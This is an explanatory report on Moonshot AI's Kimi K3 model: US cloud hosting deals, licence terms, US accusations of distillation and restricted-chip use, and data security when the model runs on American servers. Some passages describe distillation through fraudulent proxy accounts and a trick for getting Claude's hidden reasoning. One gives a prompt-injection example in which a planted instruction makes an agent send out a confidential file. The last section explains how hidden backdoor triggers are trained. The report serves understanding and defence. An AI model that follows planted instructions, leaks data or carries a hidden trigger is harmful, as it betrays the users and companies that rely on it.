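# US security and policy scrutiny of American clouds hosting the Chinese AI model Kimi K3

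## What did Moonshot discuss with Microsoft, Amazon and Google?

Kimi K3 is a large language model that reads and writes text and computer code. The Beijing company Moonshot AI announced it on July 16, 2026 and released it for anyone to download eleven days later. In August, news emerged that Moonshot was negotiating with the three big American cloud companies, Microsoft, Amazon and Google, for them to sell access to K3 and give Moonshot a share of the income. By then, senior US officials had accused Moonshot of copying an American model and illegally acquiring American chips, and the Treasury Secretary had said he might blacklist the company. Amazon began selling K3 in September anyway. Whether American clouds should carry the model is a question of security, US law in several areas and relations with Beijing. The answer depends largely on what the clouds sell, who handles the customers'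 data and how much of the money reaches Moonshot.

### Moonshot and its model

Yang Zhilin, an AI researcher who trained at Carnegie Mellon University, founded Moonshot in 2023. Its backers include Alibaba, Tencent and other large Chinese technology companies. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, Fortune, 2026) put the company's valuation after a May funding round at over $20 billion and its annual recurring revenue at over $200 million. The valuation was roughly a hundred times revenue. Moonshot was preparing to list in Hong Kong, and a company valued that highly needs new sales quickly.

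A model like K3 consists of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are set during training and determine how the model responds to users. K3 has 2.8 trillion of them, more than any earlier open model, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*. "Open" here is short for open-weight, meaning that Moonshot publishes the weights so other people can download, run and modify the model. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models private, so their customers have to send each request to a machine controlled by the developer or one of its partners.

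K3 has been published, but not everyone can run it because the model is so large, at 1.56 terabytes. It has a "mixture of experts" design, in which much of the network is split into 896 blocks and only 16 of them work on any one piece of text. The chip maker NVIDIA, which runs a trial version, puts the active portion at 104 billion parameters, under 4 percent of the whole. This greatly reduces the computation, but the operator must still keep the entire model loaded because the next piece of text may need different blocks. Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing* (2026), which disclosed the negotiations, cited analysts who expected few customers to run a system of this size on their own equipment.

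Most users therefore depend on a hosting provider, which runs the model on its own servers and sells access to it. Providers usually charge by the token, a unit of text that is often a short word or part of a longer one. K3 can take in a million tokens at a time, enough for a large collection of program code. By Gordon's figures, Moonshot charged $15 per million tokens of output at launch, compared with $50 for Anthropic's Claude Fable. K3 is still expensive by Chinese standards, as DeepSeek V4, from another Chinese developer, cost 87 cents.

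Moonshot said in its launch post that K3 performed worse overall than Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. In early coverage, Gordon reported a claim that K3 had "substantially outperformed" GPT 5.6 Sol, but Moonshot's post used those words only for one exercise, in which each model had up to 24 hours to speed up a set of low-level programs for graphics chips. Outside testers' results were close to Moonshot's overall assessment. Reuters reported that the firm Artificial Analysis found K3 comparable to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, models a step below those companies' best. The ranking site Arena.ai placed K3 first at building web interfaces. In August, a business could get most of what the top American models offered for less than a third of Fable's price.

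American companies were already using earlier Kimi models. Gordon lists the coding start-up Cursor, which used Kimi to help build its Composer 2 agent, and the delivery company DoorDash, whose technology chief said it gave lower-level work to Kimi K2.6. Thinking Machines, an American AI developer, used Kimi K2.5 to generate some early training data for its own model.

### The talks that Reuters reported

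Reuters reported on August 26 that Moonshot wanted up to 30 percent of the revenue from K3-related services on Microsoft's Azure, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google Cloud. It cited three people familiar with the talks, whom it did not name because the discussions were private. The talks were at an early stage and might lead to nothing. Microsoft, Google and AWS declined to comment, and Moonshot did not respond.

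Thirty percent is the most Moonshot was asking for, according to anonymous sources. The request is consistent with its other dealings. The same sources said that Moonshot had outlined similar terms to other major users of K3 and had already signed with some smaller cloud platforms. Chinasoft International, a Chinese IT services company, said publicly in July that it had a revenue-sharing agreement with Moonshot but did not disclose the split. Alibaba was also seeking a share of revenue from big users of its own new open model. Chinese developers who had been giving their models away were starting to charge the companies that resell them, and the American clouds were the largest potential resellers.

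One of the sources said the negotiators had not settled how to divide the revenue, who would have access to data, or how to audit token usage.

Besides a percentage, Moonshot and each cloud company would have to agree how much of a customer's bill counts as K3 revenue, since the company may sell K3 at a discount to a large customer or inside a bigger package of services. The Next Web's *Moonshot AI wants 30% of what US clouds earn from Kimi K3* called the 30 percent aggressive and pointed out that it reverses the usual arrangement, in which the platform takes a cut and leaves the developer the rest. The reversal makes some sense because the cloud company supplies the chips and electricity for every answer, and Moonshot bears none of that cost once it has released the weights.

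Auditing is awkward because the cloud provider would both count the tokens and pay Moonshot based on that count. Moonshot would want a way to check the count, which would probably require usage records from the provider's systems.

The Next Web thought data access was the provision most likely to decide the outcome. Business customers put source code, contracts and financial records into these models, and they will want to know whether a Chinese company can see any of it. A cloud has no technical need to share prompts or answers with Moonshot, because a downloaded model runs without contacting its maker. Each account's token count would be enough to calculate a payment. But the parties have to agree in writing to share only that, and as of August they apparently had not.

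Both sides had reasons to keep talking. Developers like Moonshot reach big companies mainly through large clouds, because those companies tend to buy from suppliers they already have. The clouds had customers who wanted cheaper models and could get K3 elsewhere if the clouds refused to carry it. The Next Web thought Washington's attitude might matter more than the terms.

### Why a cloud needs a contract for a free download

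Anyone with the hardware can download and run K3, and Amazon had been hosting earlier Kimi models since 2025. A contract is needed because Moonshot changed its licence, the legal terms attached to the weights.

The earlier licence, for Kimi K2 in July 2025, was the standard, very permissive MIT License with one paragraph added. That paragraph required a company to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently in any product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, according to the software developer Willison (2026). Moonshot did not ask for payment. The K3 licence is no longer called "modified MIT", and it has a stricter condition for companies in the "Model as a Service" business, its term for hosting. A host whose revenue exceeds $20 million a year must "enter into a separate agreement with Moonshot AI", according to the licence text quoted by the technology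 blog Interconnected.

The first licence set the threshold at $20 million a month and the second set it at $20 million a year, which is twelve times lower. Interconnected called the new threshold "comically low" and judged that almost every cloud platform that resells models is already over it. The clause also covers a licensee's affiliates, which seems to rule out hosting K3 through a small subsidiary. Microsoft, Amazon and Google clearly cannot sell K3 as a service of their own under the public licence alone, so they can either negotiate with Moonshot or leave the model out.

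A cloud that agreed to the full 30 percent and sold $10 million worth of K3 access in a quarter would owe Moonshot $3 million and keep $7 million, from which it would have to pay for machines, power and staff. At Moonshot's own launch price of $15 per million output tokens, and ignoring the smaller charge for input, those sales would correspond to about 667 billion output tokens. If the cloud reported 2 percent fewer tokens to Moonshot than it billed to customers, Moonshot would lose $60,000 that quarter and could hardly find out without auditing the cloud's records.

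Clouds could download K2 as a published file and owed Moonshot an acknowledgement at most. The K3 contract creates a continuing business relationship, in which the cloud pays Moonshot every time a customer uses the model. Some of the US government's legal powers apply more readily to such payments and dealings than to possession of a file.

### Four ways to use K3

A business that wants K3 can get it from Moonshot, a specialist host, or a large cloud under contract, or it can run the weights itself. "Using a Chinese model" can mean any of these, and they differ in who handles the data and who gets paid.

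| Route | Who runs the model | Who handles prompts and answers | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's own service | Moonshot | Moonshot | Moonshot |
| Third-party host, such as Fireworks AI | The host | The host | The host, any marketplace it sells through, and Moonshot if the host has signed an agreement |
| Large cloud under contract, such as Amazon Bedrock | The cloud | The cloud, and Moonshot only if the contract allows it | The cloud, which pays Moonshot a share |
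| The customer's own servers | The customer | The customer | Whoever sells or rents out the hardware |

For the first eleven days, K3 was available only through Moonshot's own service. Customers reach that service through Kimi.com, Moonshot's apps or its API, which lets other software send requests to the model. Every prompt goes to Moonshot, though the machines that process it may belong to an American company. IT168's *月之暗面Kimi借助亚马逊云科技推进全球业务发展* (2026), a promotional article in the Chinese trade press, described how Moonshot had extended its international service through Amazon data centres in several regions. In such a case, Amazon rents out the computers while Moonshot runs the service and receives the customers' text, so a server's location doesn't reliably show who controls the data on it.

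Fireworks AI, an American third-party host that runs open models developed by other companies, brought K3 to Microsoft's customers a month before the news of the talks. TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026), published on July 30, describes how the two companies divide the work on Foundry, the Azure platform where businesses choose and deploy AI models. Microsoft handles purchasing, user identity, billing and governance, while Fireworks provides the software and computing capacity to run the model.

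Fireworks probably needed Moonshot's permission as well. The licence requires it to have an agreement if its revenue is above $20 million a year, and Interconnected supposes that nearly every such platform earns more than that. Reuters' sources said some smaller clouds had already signed, and Fireworks may be one of them, but the sources gave no names. It is not obvious how the licence applies to Microsoft, which handles the billing but does not run the model.

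Nvidia also hosts K3 as a third party. Developers can try the model on its trial service under Nvidia's own terms of service, and Nvidia tells users there that it neither owns nor developed the model.

Microsoft, Amazon and Google were negotiating with Moonshot to run K3 themselves and list it beside their other models. Customers would deal only with the cloud provider, and their prompts would stay on its systems unless its contract with Moonshot provided otherwise. The provider would pay Moonshot its share of the revenue. Compared with the Fireworks arrangement, one fewer company would handle the data, and the cloud provider itself would become Moonshot's business partner.

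A customer can also run the weights on its own servers, often rented ones. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Deploying Kimi K3 on AWS* reproduces an AWS guide to doing this. Customers reserve a block of high-end Nvidia machines for a set period, build a cluster in the data centre zone where the reservation applies, and load K3 with a configuration file. Prompts then go to a system that the customer operates. Amazon collects rent for the hardware, but Moonshot seems to receive nothing, because the clause in its licence concerns companies that resell the model as a service. Few customers will want to run K3 this way because of the costs the analysts described.

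### From talks to a product on Amazon

Amazon was the most likely of the three to sign first. It had offered Kimi K2 Thinking since December 2025 on Bedrock, the AWS service that lets customers use AI models without managing servers (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock adds 18 fully managed open weight models*, 2025). Kimi K2.5 followed in February in a batch of six models, all from Chinese developers (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models*, 2026), so by the summer, Chinese models were not new to American clouds. On July 10, six days before Moonshot announced K3, IT168 reported that Kimi had joined Amazon's online software marketplace, that Bedrock would carry more of the newest Kimi models, and that the two companies planned joint products for finance, health care and manufacturing.

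K3 became available on Bedrock less than four weeks after the Reuters article. The AWS weekly roundup of September 21, republished in Releasebot's *Amazon Web Services Updates & Release Notes* (2026), lists it among the previous week's launches as "generally available", meaning open to ordinary customers with no trial or waiting list. AWS recommended K3 for coding and office work and said it was the first open-weight model on Bedrock with explicit prompt caching, which makes it cheaper to send the same long document repeatedly. The notice doesn't mention a contract with Moonshot, a percentage or access to data.

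The evidence for a revenue share comes from the Chinese business press. On the same day, Lü Qian (2026) reported in *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地*, a short item for the financial news outlet Yicai, that the rumoured revenue sharing between Kimi and overseas clouds had formally taken effect with the Bedrock launch. She wrote that clouds listing Kimi models share revenue with Moonshot according to customer usage, and that Alibaba's cloud had reached a similar arrangement. She gave no percentage and named no source for the terms.

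The licence makes her account credible. Amazon is far above the revenue threshold and sells K3 as a service, so it must have some agreement with Moonshot unless it is ignoring the licence, which would be a strange risk for a company of its size. The agreement probably includes a share of revenue, given what Moonshot was asking for in August and what Yicai reported in September. The rate is unknown, and Amazon may have accepted 30 percent or negotiated a lower one. No public document shows what it agreed to on audits or customer data.

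It is less clear whether Microsoft and Google have signed deals for K3. TMTPost's *亚马逊官宣接入Kimi K3，Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地*, another Chinese item from September 21, described the arrangement as the first in which a Chinese developer had supplied the world's three largest clouds on a revenue-sharing basis. However, it names only Amazon, and says in the same sentence that Moonshot is still working on agreements with several overseas clouds. Lü also wrote that efforts were continuing, without naming the companies involved. Microsoft's undated catalogue page, *Moonshot AI*, lists two Kimi models on Foundry, K2.5 and K2 Thinking. Both are older than K3, so the page doesn't show whether Microsoft has a contract for K3.

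As of early December 2026, Amazon sells K3 directly and very probably pays Moonshot for it. Microsoft's customers have been able to use K3 through Fireworks since July. A direct agreement between Moonshot and either Microsoft or Google is unconfirmed, though one or both may have signed without announcing it.

Moonshot has since replaced K3, the model the talks were about, with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version it announced on October 23. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported that the new version had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's overall index, a much stronger position than K3 held in the summer. The weights were on the download site Hugging Face by November 5, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). AWS's September notice names only K3. Yicai referred more loosely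 to "Kimi models", which might mean the agreement covers the new version or might just be a reporter's shorthand.

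## What do US officials accuse Moonshot of, and how strong is the evidence?

On July 22, 2026, six days after Moonshot announced K3, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made two accusations against the company on X. He wrote that Moonshot had copied abilities from Claude Fable, Anthropic's best publicly available model, and that it had obtained Nvidia chips that Chinese companies may not buy. The copying claim concerns Anthropic's terms of service and, in the officials' view, intellectual property, while the chip claim concerns export controls, the federal rules on sending goods and technology abroad. Either claim could be true without the other. Anthropic has published a good deal of evidence that Moonshot trained on the output of Anthropic's models, but none that Moonshot used Fable. The government has published no evidence for either claim.

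### What the officials said

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. Kratsios wrote that the government had information that Moonshot "distilled Anthropic's Fable for the development of its K3 model", according to *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*, a Reuters story in Hong Kong's The Standard. He also wrote that Moonshot had built "a sophisticated internal platform to conduct large scale distillation against U.S. models" and could switch quickly between methods of access to avoid detection, according to CyberScoop. *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) pointed out that Kratsios did not present evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3.

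Kratsios also wrote that Moonshot had "acquired" servers containing GB300 chips and had "accessed" such chips in Thailand. He thought the company had "likely" used them for training "its AI models". Stan (2026) quotes the passage in *White House*, an article for The Next Web, and explains that the GB300 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell line, which the US bars from sale to Chinese firms. Another site republished the article under the headline *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), which is more definite than Kratsios's claim. He said "likely", and "its AI models" might mean K3 or others.

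Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had raised sanctions a day earlier, in a Fox Business interview on July 21. He said the administration would examine prominent Chinese open-weight models for stolen intellectual property and had "the ability to sanction them because of this theft", according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). On July 22 he wrote on X that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" when Chinese firms conduct covert, industrial-scale distillation that crosses the line into theft, as quoted in Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*.

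The Standard reported Bessent's post as a threat to Moonshot. Given the timing, it surely was one, but the sentence is conditional and doesn't mention a company. Bessent's department handles sanctions, while the Commerce Department manages the Entity List, which restricts supplies of American goods and technology to the foreign parties on it.

### How distillation through a commercial service works

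AI companies routinely distil their own models, using a large "teacher" to train a smaller "student" that costs less to run. Distilling a competitor's model is harder. Anthropic, for example, sells only Claude's answers, so an outsider can collect only text.

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so Chinese labs use proxy services that resell access to American models. These services open thousands of accounts with false identities, fake or stolen payment cards and stolen access keys, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September. An earlier report, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), describes a single network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The network replaced accounts that Anthropic banned and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated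 customers.

The lab then sends prompts in bulk. Anthropic's example is a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. Any customer might send that once, so Anthropic looks for the pattern distillers produce, which is tens of thousands of variations sent through hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

The lab's software saves each prompt with its answer. Labs especially want the reasoning trace, the steps a model writes out before its final answer, because a student model can learn the method from it as well as the result. Claude now gives customers a summary instead of the full trace. Anthropic says distillers have found ways around this, such as asking Claude to "translate" its earlier reasoning into another language.

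In the last step, the lab trains the student. In the simplest version, it adjusts the student's weights to make each token of the teacher's answer more probable, given the prompt and the tokens before it. After enough examples, the student tends to respond to new prompts much as the teacher would. A lab can also have the teacher write practice tasks or grade the student's attempts, then use reinforcement learning to strengthen the behaviour that gets good grades.

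Distillation uses the same training method whether or not the teacher model's owner has agreed to it. Thinking Machines generated early training data with Kimi K2.5, whose weights Moonshot had published for others to run. Kratsios wrote that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open innovation. In Axios's reading, the administration accepts small-scale or authorised distillation, but not industrial-scale distillation that relies on fraudulent accounts, evasion or breaches of the developer's terms.

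Not everyone accepts the word "theft" for distillation. SiliconANGLE quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who wrote in June that he found it "ironic" for model developers to claim fair use of public data and then restrict distillation of their own products. It also cites the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay authors after a judge ruled that it had illegally downloaded their books. Nadella has a point about consistency, but it doesn't excuse fake identities and stolen cards. The legal position is less clear than the officials' language suggests. By Stan's account, the distillation breach that Kratsios identified was of the American labs' terms of service, which are private contracts.

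### Anthropic's evidence against Moonshot

Anthropic first named Moonshot publicly on February 23, 2026, five months before K3. It accused Moonshot and two other Chinese developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) with Claude. Anthropic attributed more than 3.4 million of these to Moonshot. It said Moonshot used hundreds of accounts and concentrated on coding, data analysis, computer vision and "agentic" work, in which a model uses software tools to carry out a task. Anthropic said it identified Moonshot from request metadata that matched the public profiles of the company's senior staff. None of the three developers had replied publicly when TechInformed covered the allegations.

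In an April 23 memo, Kratsios accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation and promised to help American companies detect it and to look for ways to punish it. *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (O'Brien, 2026), an Associated Press report on the memo, quoted Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution as saying that separating unauthorised distillation from ordinary requests would be like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack". A State Department cable from the same month, which Reuters saw, named Moonshot among the companies involved.

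Anthropic's September report also alleges that Moonshot silently forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's answers as if Kimi had written them. Anthropic says Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in one ten-day period, using a proxy network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. If the network spread those requests evenly, each account sent fewer than six a day, which would look like light personal use. According to Anthropic, Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges, extracted Claude's reasoning from them and used it for training. Anthropic attributed more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot between May and July 2026, nearly seven times the figure in its February report.

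The customers apparently did not know about the relaying. One, an engineer building a system for a large Chinese state-owned company, entered internal code and working passwords. Another, who Anthropic believes was probably connected to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance footage of one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. These people were using Moonshot's own service, not a copy of the model on another company's servers, so the relaying is better evidence about Moonshot as a business partner than about K3 as software.

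Moonshot very likely trained on Claude's outputs at scale and without permission. Anthropic's reports are detailed, with account numbers, dates and a description of the method, and Anthropic says that in some of the February cases other companies saw the same actors on their platforms. But Anthropic competes with Moonshot and campaigns for strict export controls, and it has not released the underlying logs, so outsiders can't check how it attributed the traffic.

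Kratsios's allegation was slightly different, however, because he named Fable, and Anthropic's September report offers little support for that. Anthropic says that only one of the distillation cases in the report involved Fable or the related Mythos models, and the only attempt on Fable it describes was by Zhipu, another Chinese developer. Zhipu tried to extract Fable's cybersecurity skills, found that the model's safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model. Moonshot sent the vast majority of its relayed requests to Opus, the class of Claude model below Fable. Anthropic also lists the versions of Alibaba's Qwen that benefited from Claude's reasoning, but it says only that Moonshot trained "its models" and does not mention K3.

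Moonshot could still have obtained Fable's outputs some other way. Anthropic says the company also used reasoning transcripts "harvested through other means", and some proxy services save their users' conversations with Claude and sell them to labs. Kratsios may also have intelligence he can't publish. When he made the accusation, Anthropic's policy executive Sarah Heck posted that Chinese theft of American models created serious national security risks. Her remark, as quoted in The Standard, supports his general complaint but doesn't confirm the claim about Fable.

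### Could Moonshot have distilled Fable in time?

Moonshot did not immediately answer Reuters' request for comment on Kratsios's post. Its fullest denial came on July 21, the day before the post, in response to rumours that K3 was a distilled model. Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, told reporters that K3's gains came from original work on its architecture and that K3 was not a distilled copy of existing models (Li, 2026, *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*). Huang's statement could be true even if Moonshot used some of Claude's answers in training, since a model can learn from such data without being a copy.

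Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* reported a reply to Kratsios from Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee. Xia wrote that Fable came out on July 1 and K3 on July 15, so Moonshot would have had to research, distill, train and release a frontier model in 15 days, which he said would be a Guinness world record. China's Commerce Ministry made a similar argument in a statement translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. It cited the "extremely short interval" between the Chinese and American releases and said the accusations "lack any actual evidence". The ministry also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

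Xia's dates leave out June. Anthropic released Fable that month, according to Fortune (2026), and the US government then had it withdrawn over security concerns. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) dates the withdrawal to June 12 and the return to July 1. The public therefore had access to Fable for at most twelve days in June and about fifteen in July before Moonshot announced K3 on July 16.

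Nobody could design and train a model of K3's size in four weeks. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, presented much of the technical approach at an Nvidia conference in March. DIGITIMES's *Kimi K3 surge traces to Moonshot AI's GTC roadmap* (2026) concluded from his talk that K3 took months of work. The main training run, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text, almost certainly began before Fable went on sale.

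But developers generally use distilled answers in a later stage called post-training, when they refine the model on a much smaller set of chosen examples. Four weeks is enough for some of that work, particularly if the accounts and software are already in place. Anthropic reported that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Moonshot ran a similar operation from May to July.

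Xia's joke counts against the idea that K3 is simply a copy of Fable, though Kratsios did not quite say it was. AI researchers disagreed about the timing in July, Chow reported. The dates alone can't settle the question, but they fit copying from Opus better than copying from Fable, because Moonshot was collecting Opus's answers for weeks before Fable's release and could have used them throughout the last stage of K3's training.

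### How much of K3 could distillation explain?

Several people with no obvious reason to defend Moonshot doubted that distillation explained K3's performance. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, wrote that he didn't think it could be "explained away by distillation". His opinion carries some weight because OpenAI competes with Moonshot and has complained to Congress about Chinese distillation. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert also thought people overstated distillation's effect, and that it was becoming less important as training methods changed. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) includes both views. Other researchers stressed the lack of evidence and pointed to K3's technical innovations, according to *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026).

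Moonshot could not learn from Claude's answers how to build a network with 896 expert blocks or keep it stable during training. It had to work that out itself, and others can examine the design because Moonshot published the weights. Huang Zhenxin credited three techniques in particular: an optimiser (the procedure that updates the weights during training), a more efficient way of handling long texts, and a new way of passing information between the network's layers. He said the optimiser made training on 20 trillion tokens as effective as training on 40 trillion. Moonshot also says K3's structural changes made it about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as K2. Both efficiency figures come from the company and are harder for outsiders to check than the design.

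The amounts of data support the same conclusion. If Moonshot kept all 23 million exchanges and each answer ran to 2,000 tokens, which is a guess, it would have 46 billion tokens, or about 0.2 percent of the 20 trillion that Huang mentioned. That would be far too little to give a model its general knowledge of language and the world.

It would be a very large amount for post-training, though, and post-training strongly influences how well a model writes code, uses tools and works through long problems. These skills are among K3's selling points, and Moonshot was seeking them in the campaign that Anthropic described in February. Anthropic says its own experiments significantly improved such skills with fewer exchanges than the Chinese labs had collected. Distillation could therefore have saved Moonshot months of work on these skills, but nobody outside the company can say how much it saved.

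Distillation may also make a model look better on tests than it is in use. The State Department argued in its cable that distilled models match the originals on selected benchmarks but not in full performance. In DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, compared distillation to schools teaching pupils to pass tests. But she attributed much of K3's success to talent, infrastructure and resources.

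### The chips in Thailand and China

Even a complete account of where K3's training data came from would not show which chips Moonshot used. That would take shipping records, contracts or data-centre logs, and Kratsios published nothing of the kind. He didn't say who owned the servers in Thailand, how many there were or when Moonshot used them.

He used both "acquired" and "accessed", and the difference may matter legally. "Acquired" suggests that Moonshot bought servers or took delivery of them, and a company that supplied Blackwell chips to a Chinese firm without a licence would be breaking US export rules. "Accessed" could mean that Moonshot rented time on someone else's machines, which export controls less clearly cover. Stan reported that officials had already been looking at whether companies used a loophole to ship advanced chips to Chinese subsidiaries abroad, and a memo in May had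 reaffirmed that Blackwell sales to Chinese companies were forbidden.

In the week of Kratsios's post, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the export rules, was formally investigating whether Chinese firms like Moonshot had access to advanced American chips. Schwartz reported this in The Information (*U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*) and quoted an administration official who called the discussions about adding Moonshot to the Entity List preliminary. The White House therefore announced its conclusion while the bureau was still investigating.

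Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment on the Thailand allegation. The Next Web reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with the White House on policy and thought the US should embrace Chinese AI instead of banning it. His view is not evidence about whether Moonshot had the servers, and Nvidia gains when more people run large open models because they need its chips.

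A second, better-documented chip allegation emerged on November 10. Bloomberg had seen financing documents for an August deal in which Moonshot would rent 32 servers with Nvidia B300 chips, also from the Blackwell line, in the western Chinese city of Qingyang. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) summarises the findings. The rental was worth 432 million yuan ($64.8 million), which Bloomberg estimated was roughly 350 percent above the going US rate. The servers' owner, a Beijing company called Lingmeixin, describes itself as a drone distributor. It had bought the servers from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks, and it used them and the Moonshot contract as security for a bank loan. The documents don't show where the drinks company got the servers.

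Moonshot disputes the documents, saying it has no business relationship with the servers' owner and took no part in the financing. Nvidia said the firms involved were not its customers, and the server maker, Super Micro, said it did no business with them. Bloomberg could not establish whether anyone had obtained an export licence. After Bloomberg asked for comment, the records no longer mentioned Moonshot. The change could have been an attempt to hide the company's involvement or the correction of a false entry.

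If the documents are genuine, they make it more plausible that Moonshot was willing to use restricted chips. They don't support Kratsios's claim about Thailand, and the deal came too late for K3, whose weights Moonshot had released in July. The timing would fit work on K3.1 Pro, which followed in October. But at the usual eight chips per server, the deal would cover only 256 chips, which fits fine-tuning a model or serving customers better than training one of this size from scratch.

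## Does running Kimi K3 on American servers make it safe to use?

US hosting can keep a customer's text from Moonshot, provided the contract does not give Moonshot access to it. It does not fix flaws in the model itself, because an American cloud runs the same weights that Moonshot published. American and British government testers found K3's hacking ability to be well below that of the best American models. For hidden triggers, insecure code and political bias, the most useful evidence comes from tests of DeepSeek's models, and it may not apply to K3.

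### Where a customer's prompt goes

Suppose an American insurer uses K3 on Amazon Bedrock to summarise claims. The insurer's software encrypts the text of a claim and sends it to an Amazon address. Amazon checks the insurer's credentials and passes the request to machines that hold K3 in memory. Software on those machines splits the text into tokens, runs them through the model to work out which token is likely to come next, picks one, and repeats this until the summary is complete. Amazon then encrypts the summary, sends it back to the insurer, and adds the token counts to the insurer's bill.

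Moonshot has no part in running Kimi K3 on American clouds. Amazon has long stated in its general documentation for Bedrock that AWS runs each supplier's model in accounts the supplier can't enter, and that it doesn't give suppliers the prompts or answers. The model's weights can't bypass this separation, because they are only numbers and can't open a network connection.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, works the same way. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model from Zhipu, the Beijing developer known abroad as Z.ai. CAISI staff downloaded the weights, loaded them on CAISI's own cloud servers and never contacted Zhipu's service. They reproduced Zhipu's published scores on two benchmarks, so the model evidently worked without any link to its maker.

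A customer who uses Kimi K3 through an American host avoids the risks of using a Chinese developer's own service, as long as Moonshot never receives the customer's text. *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, concludes that DeepSeek's service sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a company that the US government has designated as a Chinese military company. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot secretly relayed requests from customers of its own service to Claude. China's National Intelligence Law also obliges Chinese organisations to support state intelligence work, so a cautious customer would assume that Beijing can get any data Moonshot holds.

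The host still has to be careful with the program code that often comes with a model download, and with files in some older formats, which can run commands as they load. It can deal with these risks by reviewing or rewriting the code and accepting only file formats that store just numbers.

Data could also leak when K3 is used as an agent. A company may let K3 run commands, open web pages or send email, in which case K3 writes out each action and other software carries it out. If someone has planted an instruction in a web page that K3 reads, K3 might respond with a command to send a confidential file to an outside address. The file could then leave an American data centre without Moonshot's involvement. Limiting which addresses the agent can reach protects against this better than keeping the server in the United States.

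### How a billing audit could expose customers' data

The disputed terms on data access and token audits are connected because software counts tokens by processing the text, so an auditor needs the text to fully check the count. A request for "usage records" could mean anything from one line a month to every prompt a customer has sent.

| What the cloud gives Moonshot | What Moonshot could do with it | What it reveals about customers |
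|---|---|---|
| Monthly totals of tokens and revenue | Calculate its payment | Almost nothing, unless one customer dominates |
| Totals for each account, under a random identifier | Look for odd patterns and check discounts | How much each unnamed customer uses K3 |
| An entry for each request, with the customer's name, the time and token counts | Check the bill in detail | Who uses K3, when and how heavily |
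| Full prompts and answers | Recount every token | Everything the customer typed or received |

Monthly totals are enough for billing. The cloud would report how many input and output tokens it sold and what customers paid for them after discounts, and Moonshot would take its percentage of that sum.

A record of each request, even with no text in it, could show that a defence supplier had started feeding very long documents into K3 two weeks before a bid was due. A foreign intelligence service would find that useful, and Moonshot doesn't need such records to get paid.

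Moonshot can check the totals without exposing customers. It could buy access to K3 as an ordinary customer, count the tokens it used and compare the result with its bill. That would test whether the cloud counts tokens correctly, but not whether it left other accounts out of the total. To check for omissions, the two companies could hire an independent auditor to recount a sample of requests inside the cloud's systems and tell Moonshot only the size of any error.

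Other clauses could also let data reach Moonshot. The company might ask for examples of failed answers to improve the model, for remote access so its engineers can fix problems, or for the cloud provider to install Moonshot's own monitoring software. Suppliers of business software commonly make such requests. Amazon has not published the terms of its agreement, so a customer with sensitive data would need to ask Amazon whether they allow any of these.

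### Hidden triggers

A developer can train a model to behave normally until a prompt contains a trigger, such as a chosen word, date or name. Most of the training examples pair ordinary prompts with good answers, while a few pair prompts containing the trigger with bad ones, and training adjusts the weights to fit both. Nobody can find the rule by reading the weights, because it is spread across many numbers that mean nothing individually. Tests won't reveal it either unless they happen to include the trigger.

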